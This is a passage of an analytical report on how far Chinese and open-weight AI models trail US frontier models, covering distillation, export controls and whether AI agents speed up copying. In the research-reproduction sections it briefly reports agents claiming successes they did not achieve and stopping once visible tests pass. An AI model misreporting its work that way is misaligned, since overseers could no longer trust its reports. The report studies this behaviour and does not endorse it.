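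DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the ECI supports CAISI's result. The model scored 149.2, within a point of GPT-5, which implies a lag of eight and a half months. But four earlier Chinese models scored higher, two of them by more than 1.5 points. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, so some of the difference between its estimate of eight months and shorter estimates may come from disagreement about which Chinese model was best.

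Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind the frontier on short tasks that each test a particular skill. In a simulated attack on a company network, which takes many steps, it did worse than a model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the best at the time. The best open-weight model in the study, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the simulated attack. AISI trusts the short-task results more because it has many more of those tasks.

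Kimi K3 caused the sharpest disagreement. The day after its launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic in Arena votes on building the visible parts of websites. K3 had also overtaken Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general ranking.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score that the analyst worked out from early benchmark results. Each range is measured from the release dates of the American models that scored just above and just below Kimi K3. Epoch AI later published an ECI score almost two points higher, but it falls between the same two American models, so the second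 estimate doesn't change.

scaling01 prefers the ECI because 58 percent of the other index consists of short programming problems and tasks for AI agents, areas where Kimi K3 is strong. It was much weaker in advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, it was still behind an American model released seven months earlier.

| Comparison | Test | Date of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
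| Chinese and American models | ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 with the stricter rule; 8 points |
| Best Chinese and best American model | Votes on Arena | March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
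| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | CAISI's tests | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Open-weight and closed models | AISI's cyberattack tests | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3 and American models | ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 and American models | Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

### What makes a follower look closer than it is

Some tests are too easy to separate the best models. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on problems from a Princeton mathematics competition, but on a test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Votes on Arena may also fail to separate the best models, because a person who asks an easy question may get two good answers and choose between them on style.

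Developers can also train a model to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on tests whose questions are not public. It considers it plausible that this is because developers of open-weight models work harder to raise their public scores. Since the ECI relies on public benchmarks, it may understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

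CAISI's results fit this explanation but don't prove it. DeepSeek's model did badly on two tests that CAISI describes as held-out, the program-rewriting test and a set of abstract puzzles. It also did badly on a cybersecurity test that CAISI built from an existing collection of challenges and does not describe as held-out. The model may be worse at these kinds of task, whether or not anyone has seen the questions. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made the model look bad, whereas DeepSeek, like any developer, could choose which results to publish.

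Moonshot's own results for Kimi K3 show how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. According to scaling01, the company reported results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or the handling of very long documents.

A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities. The testers gave models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser and asked them to build attacks. The best American models gained full control of the software in an average of 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. The assessment is preliminary, uses a small set of tests, and does not estimate the lag in months. But it covers an ability that governments worry about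 and that the benchmarks behind the headlines did not measure.

### Models that nobody outside can test

Outsiders can compare only the models they have access to, and the leading companies sometimes hold back their best ones. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but its employees had been able to use some version of the model since February 24. scaling01 estimates it would have scored about 161 on the ECI.

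In late February the best model on Epoch AI's list had 156.2 points and the best Chinese model had 148.2, a gap of 8 points. If the February version of Mythos was as good as the one Anthropic announced, the real gap was almost 13. Counting the hidden model moves the date when American developers passed Kimi K3's level from March 5 to February 24, which adds only nine days to Kimi K3's lag. Omitting a secret model can therefore hide a large part of the capability gap while barely changing the lag of a follower well below that model.

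Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, so comparing release dates understates the lag only if American companies hold their models back for longer. scaling01 believes they do, partly because they test more thoroughly for safety, which might add a month to the delay. This is a guess, because companies rarely disclose when they finish a model.

### A more crowded leaderboard

Arena's rankings suggest that the gap between the leading model and the rest of the field is narrowing. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) followed 422 models from 59 organizations and averaged each model's scores in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 percent, over the 20th by 61 percent, and over the 50th by 66 percent.

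A fall of this size makes the leader noticeably harder to tell apart from the 10th model. If the leader had been 100 points ahead, for example, voters would have preferred its answers 64 percent of the time. Cutting that lead by 53 percent would reduce the share to 57 percent.

Some of this crowding could come from the number of models on the leaderboard. If the leading company releases five versions of its best model, the 10th-place model will probably be better than before, even if no competitor has improved. Raman and colleagues therefore also counted developers, and found that the number with a model within 100 points of the leader had grown 2.4-fold. So more companies are getting close to the top, at least as judged by Arena's voters.

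The study also found that developers improve most where they are weakest. When a developer was 10 points further behind the best rival in one category, its next model typically improved by 4.8 points more in that category. The model of imitation described earlier would predict this, since followers gain more when they have more to copy. But developers might also be working on their weak points without copying anyone, and the study does not separate the two explanations.

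The ECI shows no such convergence between the two countries over the same period. The best Chinese model was 4.7 points behind in July 2024 and 5.2 points behind at the end of August 2026. The two results are compatible because Arena's 10th model may well be American, and voters may no longer notice differences that still show up on hard benchmarks.

### Whether the lag is changing

The table below applies the one-point rule to Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 for six models, each the best Chinese model when it came out. The lag is the time from the release of the latest leading American model that the Chinese model equaled or beat to the Chinese model's own release. The gap is the difference in score between the Chinese model and the best American model on the day the Chinese model came out. Epoch AI has not published these lags and gaps.

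| Chinese model | Release | American model equaled or beaten | Calendar lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1-mini | 4.3 months | 3.0 points |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 months | 2.7 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | o3 | 6.7 months | 4.2 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | o3-pro | 7.6 months | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0 months | 8.2 points |
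| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.3 months | 5.2 points |

The lag shows no clear trend. It grew during 2025 and shrank in 2026. Between November 2025 and May 2026 it fell from 6.7 months to 6.0, while the gap in points almost doubled. Kimi K3 trailed by only a month more than DeepSeek-R1 had a year and a half earlier, but its gap was more than two points wider.

Daily averages, which don't depend on measuring China at its best moment, give a similar result. The lag averaged 6.3 months in 2025 and 7.3 months from January to August 2026. The gap grew proportionately more, from 5.4 points to 8.2. The lags are shorter when counted from the day the Americans moved clearly ahead, but they also grew, from 4.1 months to 6.0.

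The gap has not widened steadily since American progress sped up in 2024. It averaged 6.9 points in the second half of that year, more than in 2025. A constant lag in months would mean a wider gap in points when the leader moves faster, but the lag has varied, and a single release can change the gap by several points. The scores are also uncertain: the 90 percent range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so a difference of one point or one month between two rows of the table means little. The scores end in mid-August 2026 and leave out everything released in the fall.

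Other evidence suggests that followers have been getting closer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data showing that the lag of open-weight models narrowed over two years to 4 to 8 months. In its own cyberattack tests, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, compared with the 4 to 7 months it found for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

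More recently, however, Ahmed reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 27, 2026) that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature chips and a crackdown on distillation. This is a warning, not a new measurement, and a nine-month lag would be well within the range that Epoch AI has already recorded.

The cyberattack tests show most clearly that a short lag can leave a large gap in performance. GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind in mid-2026, but in April two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. UK AISI / CAISI found that the best American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 completed 11, and Kimi K3, a month newer, completed 17.

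## How AI developers catch up, and what holds them back

Using far less computing power, Chinese developers have stayed an average of seven months behind the best American models. They do their own research, read the leaders' papers, build on models that others release, train on answers from the leaders' models and hire experienced people, and some may also steal from the leaders. Training a model of a given quality also costs less each year. Estimates of how much each of these helps are rough and differ widely.

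### Papers, open models and people

A published method saves a follower from repeating the experiments that failed. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that developers published many of the main ideas behind today's models, including the transformer design that most language models use. The leading preprint archive received almost 45,000 AI papers in 2025, up from about 12,500 in 2021.

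Sometimes knowing that something works is enough to help other developers reproduce it. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced reasoning models within months. Epoch AI also cites a small academic team that had little public information but came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

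A follower that has read a paper on a new method still has to make the method work and then train a model, which might take three months. If followers could skip most of the experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research computing on final training runs than the leaders do. Epoch AI found that MiniMax fits this pattern but Zhipu AI doesn't. Final runs took less than half of the computing at both companies, so they still had to experiment despite copying. Two followers are too few to show how much copying saves.

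An open-weight model gives a follower the finished product of someone else's training run, and the developer can't take it back. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outsiders produced improved versions within weeks. But Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that developers often withhold the training data or the full code. A follower can adapt such a model but can't rebuild it from scratch, and learns little from it about how to make the next one.

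A follower that relies on open-weight models can draw level only with the best of them, which is itself months behind the leading models. Most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese, so open weights probably do more to help other countries catch up with China than to help China catch up with the United States. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for 1 percent of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69 percent by February 2026. Even an American developer, Thinking Machines, used material generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to train its own model, Inkling.

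New employees bring tacit knowledge, such as which promising ideas failed and how to keep a huge training run from breaking down, but they can't bring computing power. The leaders also pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for lower prices in China. But China relies less on returning workers than it once might have. Dotterrer cites an analysis of the roughly 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's R1 model, which found that nearly all had attended Chinese universities and almost half had studied only in China. Between 2019 and 2022, China's share of the world's top AI researchers rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. No one has estimated how many months of progress these shifts in talent are worth.

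Theft could help a follower catch up more suddenly than any other route. If a follower stole the parameters of the leader's best model, its calendar lag would drop to almost nothing that day. The lag would then grow again unless the follower could also train a successor, and running the stolen model for many users would take a great many chips. Outsiders can't reliably estimate how much theft has contributed to catching up.

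### How distillation works

To distill a model, a developer collects a large number of prompts, such as programming tasks. It sends them to the stronger model, the "teacher," and saves the answers, along with any visible reasoning. It throws out bad answers, such as programs that fail their tests. Then it trains its own model, the "student," by adjusting the student's parameters to make it more likely to produce each successive piece of the remaining answers.

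In the original version of distillation, from 2015, the student model learned to match the probabilities the teacher model gave to all the possible answers. For a language model, that would mean the probability of every possible next word. Companies don't usually show customers those probabilities, so a rival can copy only the text. Developers also distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones.

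*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested how much a small model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, could learn from three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the small model scored under 1 percent before training, 3 percent after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52 to 55 percent after training on the commercial models' worked solutions. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, it scored 11 percent after training on final answers and only 12 to 16 percent after training on worked solutions. Part of the gain on GSM8K probably came from learning how to set out a solution, since even a weak language model can do some school arithmetic.

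Larger distilled models retain more of the original model's ability. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a series of smaller models. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

Distillation works less well for long tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that a model trained to imitate another's behavior degrades badly as tasks get longer. A student that makes a small mistake can end up in a situation that the teacher never got into, so nothing in its training shows it how to recover. Reinforcement learning deals with this by letting a model try tasks and learn from what succeeds. But the student has to make these attempts itself, and generating them takes most of the computing, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert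 explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing needed to reach broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It calls the evidence patchy. The savings can be much larger for a developer that wants only one skill.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accused seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers.

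| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | 13 million |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February 2026 | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million |
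| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 |

OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on September 30 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In a joint advisory the same month, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), called distillation the "core" of Chinese companies' AI strategy.

The agencies don't estimate how much distillation improved the Chinese models. They also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1 and V3, so they could have contributed only to later updates.

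China's president, Xi Jinping, called for "openness" in AI development in July, amid the American accusations, according to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* This did not answer the specific claims. Lambert gave the most detailed reply. He examined the February figures and thought distillation was not crucial to the Chinese models' abilities. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, or pieces of text, enough to improve a model meaningfully in the later stages of training.

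Lambert wrote before the September disclosures. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are about nine times the February total, and would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens at his figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July were about 80 times the number he had called negligible. But the larger amounts don't affect his point that developers still have to do their own reinforcement learning.

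The exchange counts come from a competitor of the accused companies, and they show how much text those companies collected but not how much they gained from it. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank that wants stronger action against distillation, concedes that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from China's own progress. If American companies managed to cut off access for a year, the change in China's pace might be better evidence, because progress should slow by about as much as distillation had been adding.

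### Cheaper training helps both sides

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to label photographs with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such savings to better chips and better algorithms. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computing needed for this kind of task every nine months. Together, those rates would cut the cost about 160-fold over four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

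Better algorithms get the same result with fewer calculations. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. If it used all of them, it would need about 18 times as many calculations per token.

Pilz and colleagues argue that such savings have two effects. The *access effect* lets developers with smaller budgets reach a level that only the biggest spenders could reach before. The *performance effect* lets every developer, including the leader, reach a higher level on the same budget. Followers therefore reach the leader's earlier level while the leader uses the same savings to move further ahead.

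Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by two-thirds each year. The leader spends $900 million on a new model each year, and the follower spends $100 million.

| Year | Cost of matching the leader's first model | Leader's new model, at year 0 costs | Follower's new model, at year 0 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $900 million | $900 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $300 million | $2.7 billion | $300 million |
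| 2 | $100 million | $8.1 billion | $900 million |

The follower matches the leader's first model after two years, by which time the leader has a model that would have cost $8.1 billion in year 0. If R is the ratio of the two budgets and s is the yearly saving, then

calendar lag in years = ln R / ln s,

which here is ln 9/ln 3, or two years. If costs fell ninefold a year instead, the lag would be only one year, although the leader would still be getting nine times as much for its money. This matches the earlier case in which research and copying both doubled in speed, which halved the lag and left the gap alone. The formula assumes that the follower gets every saving as soon as the leader does.

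The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much help Chinese developers get from other sources. With a tenfold difference in computing and a threefold yearly saving, the formula gives a lag of 25 months. The lag falls to 11 months if both sides also increase their computing fourfold a year, about as fast as the largest training runs grew between 2010 and 2022. The actual average lag of seven months would correspond to only a twofold to fourfold difference. Distillation and other copying might account for the remaining factor of about two to five, in line with Epoch AI's guess.

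This calculation depends on the tenfold figure, which comes from comparing Anthropic with two of the smaller Chinese developers. A company as large as Alibaba may have much more computing power than those two, and would then need less help.

The leader can lose its advantage if better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader in that field gains almost nothing from cheaper training while followers keep catching up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling.

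### Why the choice of measure matters

Whether small developers eventually catch up can depend on how we measure performance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leader that increases its spending exponentially with a small developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the small developer's models keep improving, but more slowly. The paper calls a measure "meek" if the gap between the two eventually shrinks to nothing, after the biblical line about the meek inheriting the earth, and "mighty" if the gap never disappears.

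Any measure with a maximum is meek, because both developers end up close to it. A measure without a maximum is meek only if it rises more slowly than log log C, where C is computing power. A scale that rises exactly as fast as log log C would gain only 0.7 points between 10¹² and 10²⁴ calculations. Most measures without a maximum rise faster than that and are therefore mighty.

The same models can get closer together on one measure while moving further apart on another. In this invented example, each model has a fixed chance of making an error at each step, and a single error makes the whole task fail.

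| | Errors per step | Success on a 10-step task | Length of task with even odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader now | 1% | 90% | 69 steps |
| Follower now | 2% | 82% | 34 steps |
| Leader later | 0.1% | 99% | 693 steps |
| Follower later | 0.3% | 97% | 231 steps |

The difference between the models on short tasks falls from about 9 percentage points to 2, but the difference in the length of task they can handle grows from 35 steps to 462. Customers who need help with ten-step tasks will soon have little reason to pay for the better model, while those who want a model to work alone for weeks will have more reason than before. Chess is an example of the first outcome, since a cheap phone can now beat the world champion and a stronger program would make no difference to most players.

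A government that wants to limit a rival's computing power should ask what it is trying to prevent. If a model becomes dangerous once it can help a novice through a particular task, the limits only delay when the rival gets such a model. But if the danger depends on who has the stronger model, as it may between cyberattackers and defenders, the limits can preserve an advantage while they last.

Fogelson and colleagues' results concern the very long run, and the leader can pull further ahead on one measure before the follower narrows the gap. They calculate that halving a model's errors may take about 90 times as much computing. If a fixed budget bought three times as much effective computing each year, a developer would need about four years to halve its model's errors.

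### The shortage of chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Estimates of the resulting gap in computing depend on what is compared. Dotterrer says the largest American cloud companies spend five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. Washington loosened the controls in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. At the time, 18 of the world's 20 largest AI computing clusters relied mainly on chips of that generation.

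Controls should lengthen the lag because developers need chips to run experiments and serve customers as well as to train models. By the formula above, widening the difference in computing power from tenfold to twentyfold would add about three to eight months. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers are unlikely to get much closer over the next two or three years, because of the controls and the difficulty of making more chips at home. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be widening.

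Critics reply that followers who are short of chips learn to do without them. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips. Within weeks the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan's success shows that developers can train a popular model on Chinese chips, but not that they can do it as cheaply as on Nvidia's.

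More efficient methods give a follower a lasting advantage only if the leader can't copy them, and American developers can read DeepSeek's papers. Lambert thinks Chinese developers are probably only slightly more efficient than American ones. He also points out that export controls make distillation more attractive. A company that has money but too few chips can pay for a foreign model's answers, which in effect buys the computing that produced them.

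We can't tell from the record of China's lag whether export controls hold it back, because nobody knows how far behind it would have been without them. The case that they do is stronger for the next few years than for the next ten. Chinese chip factories are still years behind, but the controls guarantee them customers, and those sales help pay for better chips.

### Closed models and secret methods

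A developer can prevent distillation by keeping its best model off the market. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. But developers need revenue to pay for computing, and Lambert doubts that any leading developer will soon stop selling API access to its models.

Developers can also make copying harder without withdrawing a model. Claude now shows users only a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful than the full text for training another model. Such measures help less if only one company takes them. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to another American company's best model, which had weaker safeguards.

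Leading developers have also stopped publishing much of their research. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that new methods were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed jobs. If methods improve threefold a year, a follower that learns of each improvement six months late needs 1.7 times as much computing power to match the leader, or three times as much if it learns a year late.

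Secrecy favors American developers even more because their Chinese rivals have continued to publish. American companies can use DeepSeek's methods while keeping their own secret. This advantage may not last. Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba is also moving towards closed releases.

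## Whether AI tools make copying faster

Followers can use AI models to copy other technologies, from software to jet engines. Copying has roughly five steps: finding out what the leader did, understanding it, rebuilding it, testing the result and producing it at scale. AI agents, which work through tasks on a computer with little supervision, can now do much of the rebuilding when the technology is software or mathematics. There is far less evidence that AI speeds up physical testing and production, where followers copying hardware spend much of their time.

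In the invented example below, AI makes finding out, understanding and rebuilding ten times as fast but leaves testing and production unchanged.

| Step | Program | Program, with AI | Engine | Engine, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out | 2 months | 0.2 | 12 months | 1.2 |
| Understanding | 2 months | 0.2 | 12 months | 1.2 |
| Rebuilding | 12 months | 1.2 | 24 months | 2.4 |
| Testing | 3 months | 3 | 60 months | 60 |
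| Production | 1 month | 1 | 36 months | 36 |
| Total | 20 months | 5.6 | 144 months | 100.8 |

AI cuts the time needed to copy the program by 72 percent, but the time for the engine by only 30 percent. If the steps that AI speeds up take a share f of the total time and become s times as fast, then

new time / old time = 1 − f + f/s.

For the engine, f is one-third. Even if AI did those steps instantly, the copy would still take eight years.

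### Reproducing published research

In most tests of whether AI agents can reproduce research, the agent starts with the paper, so the tests don't measure how hard it is for a follower to learn how the original work was done. AI could help with that too. The best models can complete most of a simulated attack on a company network, so a follower might use them to steal designs and then search the stolen files.

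The easiest tests also supply the original code. CORE-Bench, for example, asks an agent to run a paper's released code and recover its results. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, and introduces a harder benchmark of 100 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. For each paper, the agent has to install the software, run the experiment and get the paper's main number within a set tolerance. A separate model grades the agent from its logs and outputs, because an agent may report a success that it didn't achieve.

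| What the paper's authors released | Papers that the best agent reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The last row is closest to the problem an AI follower faces, since the leading developers keep their code secret and often don't publish the method either. People also find it hard to reproduce papers without the original code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long replication effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64 percent) this way. That effort covered different papers, so the comparison with 15 percent is only rough.

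Many of the agents' failures look avoidable. Failed attempts used an average of 29 percent of the available computing time. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. The agents also reached partial results more often than they finished. On papers with code but no trained model, the two best agents reached at least a partial result in about two-thirds of their attempts. A person could take over from there, although the study did not measure how much time this would save.

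These results probably understate what AI could do in September 2026, because Salunkhe and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Such scores also go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

In PaperBench, an older test, AI agents try to reproduce 20 papers from a 2024 conference without the papers' code. In early results, the best agent averaged 21 percent of the available credit. On a subset of the papers, human experts scored 41 percent and the best agent scored 27 percent. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* now lists 63.5 percent for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. It's unclear how much of this is progress, because the site doesn't list which version of the test was used, and one version gives credit for code without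 running it.

Agents do better when they have more to work from. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave agents the code and data behind published studies and found much higher success rates than earlier tests had. The agents might have remembered the papers, so the researchers removed identifying details and asked a model to identify each paper. It got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for only 11.1 percent of them.

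*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a possible remedy for agents that stop too soon. The agent must record its evidence for each result and pass a set of checks before the work counts as complete. The procedure was tested in 12 runs on four papers. Three of those papers date from 2016 or 2017, and many people have since implemented their methods, so working code may have been in the agents' training data.

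### Rebuilding software

A follower can often use a leader's program without seeing its code, so it has to work out what to build from how the program behaves. The MirrorCode benchmark tests whether AI agents can do this. An agent can run the original program as often as it likes and compare the outputs with those of its own version. Salunkhe and colleagues note that 97.4 percent of attempts ended before the agent had used half its budget, because agents tend to stop once the visible tests pass. An agent may therefore copy what the tests cover and miss the rest.

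An experiment that Anthropic described in February 2026 had the same strength and weakness. Sixteen AI agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. It took them about two weeks and $20,000 of computing, and the result could compile the Linux operating system. The agents had large collections of existing tests and could compare their results with those of GCC, a free compiler that programmers have been improving since the 1980s. Their compiler did the same job as GCC, but the programs it produced were slower than GCC's, even with all of GCC's speed improvements switched off.

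AI may also make it worthwhile to copy things that nobody would otherwise try to copy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped the company's engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations," which move a system to a different language or platform. It also reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. This suggests that they can help with hardware design, but it doesn't show that they can help manufacture devices in large numbers at a competitive price.

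### The cost of checking

An agent saves time only if checking its work takes less time than doing the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's latest estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

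EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself said some of that increase may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Success also varied widely by task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. AI developers need serving code for production at scale, and a Chinese company that moves its models to unfamiliar Chinese chips needs a lot of it. Agents may therefore help least with a job that matters a great deal to followers.

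Suppose that a task takes a researcher T hours, checking an agent's result takes c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch, then

average human time = c + (1 − p)T.

If a task takes three hours and checking the agent's work takes half an hour, a 23 percent success rate cuts the researcher's average time to 2.8 hours, a saving of 6 percent. A 46 percent success rate cuts it to 2.1 hours, a saving of 29 percent. But if the check takes an hour and a half, handing the task to the agent wastes time even at the higher success rate. An engineer testing a turbine blade is in a much worse position, because the test takes far longer than any design work the agent could save.

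### Mathematics as the favorable case

Mathematicians have begun to use AI agents to rewrite known proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This is a kind of copying, because the results already exist, but the agents have to rebuild each proof in another form and fill in any steps the original left out.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude took 11 days to formalize a proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995. Dozens of agents, working largely on their own, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had £1 million over five years for a project that promised to formalize much less of the proof but also included a guide for human readers. Buzzard confirmed Anthropic's proof by running it through a checker. In Xena's *FLT*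 (2026), he wrote that it follows the early literature faithfully and adds no new mathematics.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger job, in which dozens of agents translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean in 24 days. The classification lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. An earlier team took six years, finishing in 2012, to translate one early part of it, the Feit–Thompson theorem, into Coq, an older proof-checking language. Axiom also had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published record, and for one theorem it found a problem in the published argument and used a different one. A follower that copies from imperfect documents needs to be able to notice and repair such errors.

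People still did a lot of the organizing. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and say they gave the agents an initial blueprint of the proof. Nine days after that release, Axiom published *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a computer-checked version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Other people and agents can reuse its theorems directly instead of rebuilding them.

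*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that, in a second attempt at Fermat's theorem, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the earlier team. They had a newer model and many more agents, but they also began with a list of 59 milestones on the way to the theorem and 47 results that the earlier team had proved. In that respect they resembled a follower that had obtained part of the leader's work. Because all these things changed at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the head start.

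Mathematics suits agents unusually well. Nearly everything they need is published, and they can divide the work among hundreds of copies. The proof checker Lean rejects faulty steps without a laboratory or a human referee, so an agent loses little by failing many times. A correct proof also needs no factory, whereas turning a correct chip design into a working chip takes much more work.

### Knowledge that papers leave out

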